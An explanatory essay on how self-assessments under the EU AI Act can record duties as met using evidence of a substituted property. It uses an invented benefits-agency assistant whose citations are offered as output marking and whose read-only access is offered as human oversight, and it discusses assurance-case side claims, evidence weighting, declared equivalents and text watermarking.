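# When a safety requirement is answered with a different property

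## How an AI self-assessment turns a legal duty into a claim

Organisations that build or run an AI system often have to check it against a legal rule themselves and write down the result. This is a *self-assessment*. The *required property* is whatever the rule requires to be true of the system, including for whom, when and under which conditions. Sometimes a team records the rule as met but backs the entry with evidence of a *substituted property*, which is related to the required one and often worth having, but different from it.

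Two duties in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, are easy to answer with the wrong property. One requires suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output with a machine-readable signal, so that others can detect it as artificial. A team may try to meet this duty by having its system cite sources, which helps readers check a statement but doesn't help anyone detect that a machine wrote it.

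The other duty is human oversight, which requires that people be able to understand, question, override and stop a high-risk system while it is in use. A team may respond by making the system read-only, so that it can read data but cannot change records or take actions. This restricts what the software can do by itself, but does not ensure that a person relying on its answers would notice a wrong one.

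In an invented case, both swaps appear in one file. In spring 2026, a national benefits agency launches an assistant for its caseworkers, which it built on a purchased language model. A caseworker types a question about a claim, such as whether two years of work abroad count towards entitlement, and gets an answer that cites the statute and the agency's guidance. The assistant also drafts letters to applicants. It can read case files but cannot change any record. In the compliance file, the team that built the assistant reports both duties as met. For the marking duty, it notes that every answer carries citations. For the oversight duty, it notes that read-only access means nothing happens to a claim unless a caseworker does it.

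### From legal text to verdict

A self-assessment has five steps, from the wording of the Act to the entry "met": the legal text, the required property, the claim, the evidence and the verdict. The property being assessed can change from one step to the next.

A team can start from the wrong version of the legal text. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Organisations that supply or use AI systems previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They now have to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. A log of training sessions is decent evidence for the new duty, but it would have been weaker evidence for the old one because it doesn't show what the staff learned. Outdated wording is also easy to find.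 The European Commission's web edition of *Article 43*, which the omnibus changed, carries a notice that the text does not yet reflect the amendment.

A team also has to classify its system correctly, because the oversight duty covers only high-risk systems. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate a person's eligibility for public benefits. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, describes two chatbots for case handlers that resemble the benefits assistant. The Commission treats a chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular application as high-risk, since its answers materially influence the decision. It exempts one that only supplies existing facts, such as the applicant's age, for the case handler to review. The benefits assistant answers legal questions, so it is high-risk. If the team had described it as a search tool, they might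 have dropped the oversight duty from the file before anyone assessed it.

The exact line for high-risk classification is not quite settled, because the Commission has published its guidelines only as a draft. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark, although they are not binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, puts the final version at the end of 2026.

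Next, somebody restates the legal text as a property that can be checked. In EU product law, standards bodies do much of this work. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) explains that legislators fix the essential requirements and leave the technical detail to the European standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows the resulting harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards for the AI Act are late, which is one reason the European Parliament and Council gave for postponing the high-risk duties. A team working without them has to restate the requirements itself, and qualifying words get lost in the process. "Machine-readable" and "detectable" become "transparent", a word the team can find in the title of the Act's own chapter on marking. An assistant that cites its sources is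 transparent in an ordinary sense. Similarly, "a person can override the output" becomes "a human stays in control", which sounds true of any software that cannot act alone.

The claim is the sentence the team is prepared to defend. For the benefits assistant, that sentence is "Every answer shows its sources", which is true. Adding "and therefore its output is marked" would make it an argument, which a colleague could dispute. The file contains only the first sentence, next to the number of the article, so readers have to infer for themselves that the output is marked, and may do so without noticing.

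Under the amended Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities the information they need to assess it, in a clear and comprehensive form. The law therefore requires these providers to show how their evidence relates to the requirements, as well as to supply accurate documents.

Teams tend to offer evidence they can record. The assistant's logs show citations on every answer, and an export of its permission settings shows that it has no write access. Both records are easy to produce and would hold up in an inspection. It takes far more work to show that a caseworker under time pressure would catch a wrong answer about work abroad. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) argues in general terms that the Act's oversight duty concerns a capability, while outsiders can observe only procedure, such as whether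 someone assigned an overseer and gave training. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, uses this legal argument to motivate a model of liability contracts and does not measure what companies do. The argument does explain why a team acting in good faith might cite the permission settings as evidence of oversight.

Finally, the team writes "met" next to the article number. The entry then carries the name of the original duty, regardless of which property the evidence concerned. A manager who reads only the summary sees "human oversight: met" and cannot tell that the entry is based on a permission setting.

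How a reviewer can find the fault depends on the step at which it occurred. If the team kept the required property but attached the wrong evidence, a reviewer can find the fault by comparing the claim with the evidence. If the property changed in the restatement, the claim matches the restated property and the evidence supports the claim, so only a reviewer who goes back to the legal text will see the problem.

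### Who does the assessing

The Act divides duties between two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system professionally. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* notes that a business can hold both roles and then has both sets of duties. The same applies to the benefits agency. As provider, the agency has to mark the assistant's output and design the assistant so that people can oversee it. As deployer, it has to assign the oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority to use it. The read-only setting is part of the design and has no bearing on the duty to assign oversight.

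Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, its provider must take it through a *conformity assessment*, the process of demonstrating whether it fulfils the requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures and notes that systems below the high-risk threshold need none. The procedure depends on why the system counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use. For seven of them, including education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, the provider follows the *internal control* procedure, which involves no outside body. This procedure applies to the benefits assistant.

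Under *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider makes three checks. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the essential requirements. It also verifies that the design and development process, and the plan for monitoring the AI system after release, are consistent with that documentation.

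Only the second check could expose a substituted property, because it requires the provider to return to the law's requirements. But the provider does this check by reading its own documents, and the readers may be the same people who changed "override" to "in control" a few months earlier. The third check adds little protection, because the assistant's development process is entirely consistent with a document that describes read-only access.

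Outside assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, are involved in fewer cases. For biometric systems, the remaining area in Annex III, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. If these do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices follow the procedure for the product, which often involves a third party. If the product rules let a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards assess its own product, the amended Article 43 still allows this, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

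Berendt and colleagues object to the reliance on internal control, which they see as conflicting with basic principles of independent oversight, and call for mandatory third-party audits. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company with an interest in such audits. There is still a case for a second reader, because someone who did not write the restatement is better placed to compare it with the law. Outside assessment has a weakness too. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, report that scholars have criticised the use of private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess. The Commission has the power to extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas. When it does so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available.

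Conformity assessment does not cover the marking duty, even when the system is high-risk, because it concerns requirements in Chapter III of the Act and marking belongs to Chapter IV. When the agency records marking as "met", it is therefore only making a declaration, which a national market surveillance authority may or may not test later. The Commission has backed a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, signing the code helps an organisation demonstrate compliance but does not discharge the duty. Organisations that do not sign must convince the authority that their own measures are adequate, and the authority may ask for a detailed comparison with the code's measures. An agency whose only measure is a list of citations would find that comparison hard to write. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million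 or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

### When the duties apply

The omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved most of the relevant dates. The date for the transparency duties in Article 50 is still 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. The amending regulation gives the following timetable.

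| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties under Article 50, including output marking by new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Output marking by generative systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Final date for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

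The last row comes from a transitional rule. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the high-risk duties begin to apply to its category, those duties do not cover it until its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the European Parliament and Council required providers and deployers to comply by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

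The marking duty has applied to the benefits assistant since 2 December 2026 at the latest, so the agency may already be in breach if citations are all it has. The oversight duty does not apply yet. If the design stays essentially the same, the agency has until August 2030 to find out whether its caseworkers can really overrule the assistant, but a significant redesign after 2 December 2027 would make the duty apply immediately.

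## When showing one property proves another

The benefits assistant's read-only setting is good evidence for some requirements. Suppose the agency's security rules also forbid the assistant to delete case records. The team exports the permission settings, which show that the assistant's account has no write access. If the assistant can reach the records only through that account, it cannot delete them, and the team has proved one property by showing another. But the same export does very little to prove that the team has met the human oversight duty. Each entry needs a statement that links the evidence to the requirement. That statement is true and easy to check for deletion, but the team never wrote one for oversight.

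Let R be the property the rule requires and Q the property the team shows. Let C be the context in which the organisation uses the system: who works with it, on what tasks and through which accounts. The argument then has three lines:

1. The system has Q.
2. In context C, every system that has Q also has R.
3. Therefore the system has R.

Line 2 is the *side claim*, and Q is the substituted property. Evidence for line 1 does not support line 2. A log of a million cited answers is stronger evidence that the assistant cites sources, but it does not show that citing sources amounts to marking. A team that offers Q as proof of R has to support both lines, and the agency's file supports only the first. R may still be present. The caseworkers may be very good at catching wrong answers, but the file gives no reason to think so.

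All this applies only if Q and R are different properties, not just different wordings of the same one. *The Anatomy of Software Requirements* (Meyer, Bruel and colleagues, 2019) defines a property as something that is either true or false in a given context, and a statement as a human-readable expression of a property. "Today is Sunday" and its French translation are two statements of one property. A team can therefore reword a legal duty however it likes, as long as the new sentence is true of exactly the same systems as the old one. Restating the marking duty as "the output is transparent" fails that test because the new sentence is also true of some systems that don't mark their output.

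### Side claims in safety cases

Safety engineers write such links down in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It is one kind of *assurance case*, which can also concern other properties, such as security. Car makers use safety cases to show that they comply with their industry's functional safety standard, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), and medical device makers use them too. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) traces the format to the 1970s, when developers first had to supply an argument for how a system's design, checks and tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s, engineers began to organise the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the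 bottom.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the format to AI, using a case whose top claim is that deploying an AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The argument is that the system lacks the ability to cause the harm. A developer might support it by showing that the model failed a set of hacking tests, but would then need a side claim that the tests cover what real attackers would ask the model to do.

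Bloomfield and Netkachova's *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014) derives a small set of standard steps from the structure of real cases. One is substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, give a template for the most common use. An engineer wants to claim that a component has some property, such as that a sensor is reliable. That is hard to demonstrate directly, so the engineer claims instead that the sensor meets a list of requirements. The template adds a side claim that meeting the list is equivalent to having the property. To support it, the engineer must show that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. If the list leaves out performance in fog, a sensor could meet every item and still be unreliable.

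Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they often leave side claims out of their own diagrams to save space, though in a real application somebody would have to write them out and justify them. In many existing cases, the lower claims only suggest the upper one. Bloomfield and Rushby want the lower claims to imply it, with a side claim where necessary, so that doubts about that step are not overlooked. For work in progress, they propose a placeholder side claim meaning "something is missing here", which has no evidence under it and stays visible until somebody deals with it. A one-line entry of that kind in the agency's file would have been honest.

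*DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) measures the strength of an assurance case by how easily a sceptical reviewer can find its flaws from the individual steps, without having to test the finished system. The agency's marking entry is weak by this measure because it leaves out the step most likely to be wrong.

The best-known failure of an unstated side claim comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Forces examined planes returning from combat and found more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines, which seemed to show that the fuselage needed armour. Using this damage data to decide what would help planes survive required the side claim that returning planes had been hit in the same places as lost ones. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that this was false. Planes with heavy engine damage were missing from the data because they had crashed, so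 the armour belonged on the engines.

### Counterexample pairs

A reviewer can test a side claim by trying to imagine a system that has Q but lacks R. If such a system could exist in context C, the side claim is false. For the marking duty, one example is an assistant that cites the statute under every answer but outputs plain text with no signal that software could detect. The reviewer can then look for a system that has R but lacks Q, such as an image generator that embeds a detectable watermark in every picture but cites nothing. The two systems form a *counterexample pair*, which proves that neither source citation nor output marking guarantees the other.

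For human oversight, the reviewer might imagine two assistants. The first is read-only, but caseworkers paste its every answer into the decision without reading it. The second can change records, but only after inspection by a trained caseworker, who can refuse the change, undo it or switch the assistant off. The second may carry other risks, but it gives people more control.

Only a system with Q and without R refutes the side claim. Looking for a system with R and without Q is still useful, because if none can exist, Q is necessary for R. For example, a caseworker cannot override the assistant's answers without some means of rejecting them, so oversight requires such a means. A reviewer who finds none can fail the system at once, but a reviewer who finds one still doesn't know whether anybody uses it.

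The context limits which imagined systems count as counterexamples. A critic of the deletion argument might point out that a read-only assistant could still delete records through a second account with wider permissions. This refutes the side claim only if the agency's assistant might have such an account. If the team has restricted the claim to assistants with a single account, the critic's example doesn't apply, but the team must show that the assistant has only one account and will not acquire another.

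A team can misuse this freedom by narrowing the context until the side claim becomes trivial. For example, "Where caseworkers check every answer and overrule the wrong ones, read-only access guarantees human oversight" is true, but only because the context already includes human oversight. Read-only access contributes nothing, and the team still has to show that the caseworkers do check, which the file should have shown in the first place.

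### How a substituted property can be close to the required one

A substituted property is plausible as proof because it is really related to the required one. The table gives an invented example of each common relation.

| Relation | Property required | Property shown |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | A caseworker can stop the assistant in time | The screen has a stop button |
| Part | All generated text, images and audio carry a mark | The images carry a mark |
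| Correlate | The answers are correct | Caseworkers rate the answers highly |
| Same property, another object | The assistant is secure | The agency's office network is secure |
| Same property, another audience | Applicants can understand the explanation | The developers can understand it |
| Same property, another time | The current version is accurate | Last year's version was accurate |

What a team has to add depends on how the property it has shown relates to the one required. If the first is a precondition for the second or a part of it, the team can build on its evidence by showing the rest. If the two are only correlated, as satisfaction and correctness may be, more satisfaction ratings won't show that the answers are correct. The team has to measure correctness itself, or at least show that ratings track it among these caseworkers and on these questions.

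A change of object is the easiest to overlook, because the name of the property stays the same. Meyer and colleagues distinguish between properties of a *system*, of the *project* that builds and runs it, and of the *environment* around it. "The team reviews its code every month" describes the project. Those reviews may well lead to a secure system, but the system could still be insecure.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets security requirements for businesses that handle card data. Some of these businesses use software from vendors that follow a separate standard for secure development, which gives assurance that the vendors release security patches promptly. The council accepts this assurance as support for some of the business's own duties, but states that the business remains responsible for installing the patches.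 A vendor's record of releasing patches promptly does not prove that a particular business has installed them.

### What such evidence is worth in numbers

A reviewer who finds Q can often still count it as some evidence for the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how to judge how much it counts. Evidence must fit the claim and also discriminate between the claim and its negation, so it should turn up much more often when the claim is true than when it is false.

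Let *p* be the probability a reviewer gives to compliance before seeing the evidence. Let *a* be the share of compliant systems in which the evidence appears, and *b* the share of non-compliant systems in which it appears. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the probability of compliance once the reviewer has seen the evidence:

*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

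In a hypothetical set of 1,000 systems, 500 comply with the marking duty and 500 do not. Source citations appear in 95% of the compliant systems and 90% of the others. A reviewer who selects every system with citations gets 475 compliant and 450 non-compliant ones. The chance that a selected system complies is 475 out of 925, or about 51%, compared with 50% for the full set.

Now suppose the evidence is a test in which independent software looks for the mark in a sample of output. 95% of the compliant systems pass and, through false alarms, so do 5% of the others. That gives 475 compliant systems and 25 non-compliant ones, so a system that passes has a 95% chance of being compliant. Both kinds of evidence appear in 95% of compliant systems. They differ only in how often they appear in non-compliant systems, and a compliance file normally doesn't include that rate.

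| Appears in compliant systems | Appears in non-compliant systems | Chance of compliance if found | Chance of compliance if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 100% | 90% | 53% | 0% |

The last row describes a precondition, which every compliant system has by definition. A system that lacks it can't be compliant, but having it is only very weak evidence of compliance. This is why a stop button belongs on a reviewer's checklist even though it is poor proof of oversight.

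The estimate also depends on the starting probability. If only 20% of systems comply, citations raise the estimate to 21%, and the detection test raises it to 83%.

A thick file of weak evidence supports a claim less than it appears to. Ten independent items, each as weak as the citations, would raise a 50% probability to about 63%, and it would take 55 of them to reach 95%. The items in a real file are rarely independent. Once a reviewer has seen that the assistant cites sources, another thousand log entries showing the same thing add almost nothing.

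Bloomfield and Rushby also describe a single score for the weight of evidence, (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*), which the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed. The score is near zero for evidence that does not help distinguish a true claim from a false one, and negative for evidence that counts against the claim. The citations score 0.03 and the detection test scores 0.90.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's own worked example, testers have a *test oracle*, which is a means of judging whether each test result is correct. They have validated it extensively, but against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed even a little since then, that validation is not evidence of how well the oracle performs on the changed requirements. Without more information about what changed, Bloomfield and Rushby put the score at zero.

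In most cases, though, they advise using "low", "medium" and "high" for these judgements instead of numbers. That seems right for self-assessments, where nobody has counted how many non-compliant systems show each kind of evidence. A rough answer is often enough. For example, developers build assistants to cite sources for reasons unrelated to marking, so citations should be about as common in unmarked systems as in marked ones.

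Doubt about the side claim also limits confidence in the conclusion. If a team is 99% sure of Q but gives the side claim a 20% chance, the argument justifies about 20% confidence in R, since both have to hold. Confidence also falls as an argument gets longer, even when every step is good. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-component fragment of their cyber case, treated the components as independent and assumed that the conclusion needed all of them. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect a full case to be harder still, though an argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might do better.

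### Fraud, partial compliance, Goodhart's law and avoision

Someone committing fraud intends to deceive, and may forge the evidence or present genuine evidence for a conclusion they know to be false. In a faulty substitution, the evidence is usually genuine and the team often believes the conclusion. The two can overlap, because a team can deliberately leave out a side claim it knows is false. The file looks the same either way, so a reviewer can reject the entry without deciding what the team intended.

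A team that complies partially meets part of a requirement and reports only that part as met, as in "images marked, text not yet", so the reader knows what is missing. If the team reports the same evidence as "marking: met", it substitutes marking images for the full requirement.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The measure can start out as excellent evidence. Suppose a certain training record appears in 95% of organisations with effective oversight and 5% of those without. Regulators start to ask for it, so organisations produce it whether or not their oversight works, and the share among those without effective oversight climbs from 5% towards 90%. The record is now weak evidence, although its content has not changed. A substituted property can be weak evidence from the start, as source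 citations were when they were first offered as evidence of marking.

The most closely related concept is *avoision*, a blend of avoidance and evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term to conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm. The paper sorts possible strategies under the AI Act by whether the firm tries to place its system outside the Act, fit it into an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or get it into a category with lighter duties. As a precedent, the paper cites seed producers who, when the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms, used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover.

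A firm that succeeds at avoision no longer has to show R, because it has arranged for the duty not to apply. A firm that substitutes another property for R is still under the duty, and reports that it has met it. If R turns out to be missing, that firm has broken the letter of the law as well as its purpose.

Yew and colleagues describe a "human veneer", a layer of people placed on top of an AI system so that the firm can argue that the combination is not really machine-based or autonomous and so falls outside the Act's definition. They object that the risk remains, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. The benefits agency could use the statement "a caseworker takes every decision" in this way, to argue that the Act does not cover its assistant, or it could use the same statement as proof that it meets the human oversight duty. The weak point in both arguments is the assumption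 that a person who formally decides also judges independently. The strategies in the paper are mostly hypotheses, because the Act was too new in 2025 for much avoision to have been documented.

### Declared equivalents

An engineer could fairly object that this makes compliance too rigid, because whoever wrote the rule had certain technologies in mind and a team with a newer design may know a better way to protect people. The safety literature gives this objection some support. Shankar and colleagues note that many safety standards prescribe development processes and assessment procedures, which affect safety only indirectly. The required property can itself be a stand-in for what the regulator cares about, and a team that departs from it may serve the regulator's purpose better than one that complies. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that standards bodies increasingly set objectives for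 new technologies and leave the means open.

This is a good argument for letting teams use other measures. It does not justify recording the original requirement as met. A team can keep its freedom of design by offering a *declared equivalent*: it states openly that it is not doing what the rule prescribes, names what it is doing instead and argues that this protects at least as well. Aviation law, the payment card standard and the AI Act all provide for this, but they differ in how much the applicant has to prove and to whom. (Medical device regulators also use a notion of equivalence, in which the comparison is with an older product.)

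**Aviation.** Before an aircraft design can enter service in the United States, its maker needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under section 21.21 of the aviation regulations (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), the FAA must find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, or that "factors that provide an equivalent level of safety" compensate for any it does not meet. This alternative applies only to airworthiness, so a quieter cabin or a stronger wing cannot make up for a breach of the noise or emission limits.

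The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) sets out the procedure. The applicant has to request the finding and supply all the data the FAA needs to make it. The FAA then writes a memorandum that lists the regulations concerned, explains why the applicant needs the finding and describes the design features that make it necessary. The memorandum must also describe the compensating features, such as design changes, operating limits or extra equipment, and explain how they provide the level of safety the regulation intended. That explanation is a written side claim. The FAA must approve the memorandum before it issues the certificate, and it publishes the text so that competitors, airlines and later applicants can read the reasoning.

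Under PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, a business with a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint may use a *compensating control* in place of a requirement. The PCI Security Standards Council says the control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, go beyond what the standard already requires, and address any additional risk from not following the original requirement. The business fills in a worksheet with the constraint, the objective of the original requirement, the added risk, and how it tested and will maintain the control. An assessor reviews every compensating control each year.

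The standard includes an example of a substitute that fails. A business must encrypt administrators' passwords when sending them over the network, so that nobody can intercept and read them. A business that doesn't cannot compensate by requiring complex passwords or locking accounts after repeated failed attempts. Those measures make passwords harder to guess but don't stop an interceptor from reading them, and the standard already requires both. The council does accept combinations of measures that address the right risk. For example, if a vendor has not yet released a patch for a flaw that attackers could exploit over the network, a business may isolate the affected part of the network, restrict which devices can connect to it and monitor all the traffic that reaches it.

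A business that could meet a requirement but prefers another method must use a separate route, the *customized approach*. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends it only for organisations with strong risk management of their own, in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*. The approach gives a business more freedom to design its control but subjects it to more outside checking. The business must meet the standard's stated objective for the requirement, analyse the risk, test its control and give the results to an assessor. The assessor, who must not have helped design the control, then devises and runs further tests. A business that only fills in the self-assessment questionnaire cannot use the customized approach unless it brings in a qualified assessor.

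Article 41 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission adopt technical rules called *common specifications* when suitable harmonised standards are missing. According to JD Supra's *Standardization for Compliance in the European Union’s AI Act*, a high-risk system that follows these specifications is presumed to meet the requirements they cover. A provider may depart from them, but according to the European Commission's *Article 41*, it must then "duly justify" that its own technical solutions meet the Act's requirements to a level at least equivalent to the specifications.

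This lets providers replace the specification, which is one way of meeting the requirement, but not the requirement itself. If a common specification called for a particular kind of warning on the caseworker's screen, the benefits agency could propose a different warning, but it would still have to show that caseworkers can understand, question and override the assistant. The provision does not cover output marking, which is not among the high-risk requirements.

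| | US aviation rule | PCI DSS compensating control | AI Act, Article 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant departs from | An airworthiness requirement | A security requirement | A common specification |
| When it may do so | It cannot show literal compliance | A documented constraint prevents compliance | It chooses another technical solution |
| What it must prove | Compensating factors give an equivalent level of safety | The control meets the original intent, gives similar defence and offsets added risk | Its solution meets the Act's requirements at least as well |
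| Who judges the proof | The FAA, before certification | An assessor, every year | Often the provider itself, before release |

The last row matters most for self-assessment. An aircraft maker has to persuade someone else that its side claim is true. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the same team may write the justification and accept it, even though the "at least equivalent" standard sounds demanding.

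Even so, having to write the justification would expose the weakness in the agency's oversight entry. Suppose a common specification required a second caseworker to review a sample of the assistant's answers, and the agency wanted to rely on read-only access instead. The agency would have to name the risk that the review addresses, which is that a caseworker accepts a wrong answer about, say, two years of work abroad, and explain how read-only access reduces that risk. Read-only access does not reduce it, because it stops the assistant from altering a record, and here the caseworker enters the mistake by hand.

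## Source citation and the duty to mark AI output

The benefits agency's marking entry relies entirely on citations. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires output to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The provider's technical solution must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) split the duty to mark AI output into two parts. A provider must put a mark in the output and give people a means of detecting it. A provider that embeds a perfect mark but offers no detector does not comply. Software must be able to find and extract the mark without human help, and the detector must return a result that a person can read. The guidelines are not binding, because only the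 EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission wrote them for the authorities that will enforce it.

The four qualities describe what the mark and the detector achieve together. The last column gives invented examples of failure.

| Quality | What the mark and detector must do | How a marked letter could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Let people distinguish the system's output from other content | The detector returns a score that no reader understands |
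| Reliable | Identify the output accurately in normal conditions | The detector flags letters that caseworkers wrote themselves |
| Robust | Stay accurate after common changes and deliberate attacks | The mark disappears when somebody replaces a few words |
| Interoperable | Work across different systems and providers | A reader has to try dozens of separate detectors |

A provider's small budget doesn't make marking technically infeasible, because feasibility doesn't depend on the provider's own resources. Under the Act, the cost of a solution is a separate consideration.

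### How marks work

Independent experts wrote the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which covers marking and labelling. It relies mainly on watermarks and signed metadata.

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version in its Claude models, which builds on a method Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. For example, a letter might say that the agency "needs" two more documents or that it "requires" them. Normally a random number determines the choice, but with a watermark it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can test whether the words in a text match the choices the key would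 produce.

A simplified calculation shows why the length of the text matters. Suppose every free choice is between two equally good words, and the key determines which one is used. Text from any other source matches the key's choice about half the time. Suppose a watermarked letter still matches 80% of the time after some editing. With ten free choices, it has eight matches, and an unmarked letter would have at least that many by chance about 5% of the time. With 100 free choices, it has 80 matches, which an unmarked letter would reach less than once in a billion times.

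At some points in a text, the model has no choice about the next word. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". The same should hold for the number of an article in a statute or the title of a guidance document, so the citations in the assistant's letters are among the worst places to put a watermark.

Signed metadata is a note inside a file that records that an AI system made or changed the content. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the note. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, considers an open standard called C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for such metadata. Taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format can easily remove the note.

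Fingerprinting and logging leave the output unchanged. A provider that logs its output keeps verbatim copies, which people can search to check a text. A fingerprint is a condensed description of the content that still matches after small changes. The Act's recitals mention both. The Code allows them as an addition but does not accept either one alone.

What a provider must do under the Code depends on the form of the output.

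| Output | Marks required |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Text in a file that can hold metadata, such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Free-form text, such as a chat answer | A watermark |
| Free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words | None |

The Code also makes an exception for products such as a car's navigation system, where a single layer is enough if technical measures keep the output inside the product.

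If the agency emails the benefits assistant's letter as a PDF, the letter can carry both marks, the metadata and the watermark in the wording. If the agency prints and posts it, only the watermark reaches the applicant. The Code lists printing and scanning among the ordinary operations that marks should survive, as far as technically feasible.

The applicant may not be able to check the watermark herself. Detectors for free-form text are less reliable than other detectors, so the Code lets providers restrict them for now to verified experts, such as authorities, journalists and independent researchers. This is a weakness in a duty meant to help ordinary people, though a public detector that was often wrong could mislead them.

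A provider can propose a different technique if it proves to the authority that the technique is at least as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. This is a declared equivalent, and the agency could in principle offer its citations as one. It would then have to measure how often a citation-based detector misclassifies letters, using a sample that includes both letters written by the assistant and letters written by people.

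### What a citation shows

A citation is a writer's claim about where a statement comes from. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a way to make such claims checkable when AI agents work in regulated fields. The agent records the source's address, the exact excerpt and the time of retrieval. A program later fetches the source and checks that it has not changed and that it contains the excerpt. Few ordinary citations are this strong. Yet the check would give the same result whether the assistant or a caseworker had written the letter, because it compares only the excerpt and the source.

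Written out in full, the team's argument for the letters would be:

1. Every letter that the assistant drafts cites its sources.
2. Software can read the citations.
3. Software that finds citations in a letter can conclude that an AI system wrote it.
4. Therefore the letters are marked in machine-readable form and detectable as AI-generated.

The agency can easily check the first premise, although its logs so far cover only the answers to caseworkers. The second premise is true in an ordinary sense, since a program can extract links and article numbers. It may also be why the argument appeals, because "machine-readable" is the most technical-sounding phrase in the duty and citations seem to satisfy it.

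The third premise, the side claim, is false. Caseworkers cited the statute in their letters long before the agency had an assistant, so a detector that looked for citations would flag much of its old correspondence.

A program that treats citations as the sign of AI misclassifies both a pensions researcher's own report with 200 footnotes and an AI-written letter with a watermark and no references. A watermark detector with the right key should classify both correctly.

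Watermarks are imperfect evidence too. Anthropic admits that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that a complete rewrite removes it. But a long text that no Claude model has touched should match the key only by an extraordinary coincidence, whereas citations are common in human writing.

A robust solution under the Act still identifies AI output after changes such as an applicant photocopying or retyping the letter. A reference to a statute survives almost any such change, which is an advantage over marks, but it doesn't identify the letter as AI output.

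The team could fix the argument by having the assistant add a signed code to every reference, publishing how to read it and barring caseworkers from using it in their own letters. Software could then recognise the assistant's letters. But it would recognise them by the code rather than the citations, so the team could just as well attach the code to the date or the agency's logo. The team would also have to show what happens when a caseworker deletes the references while editing.

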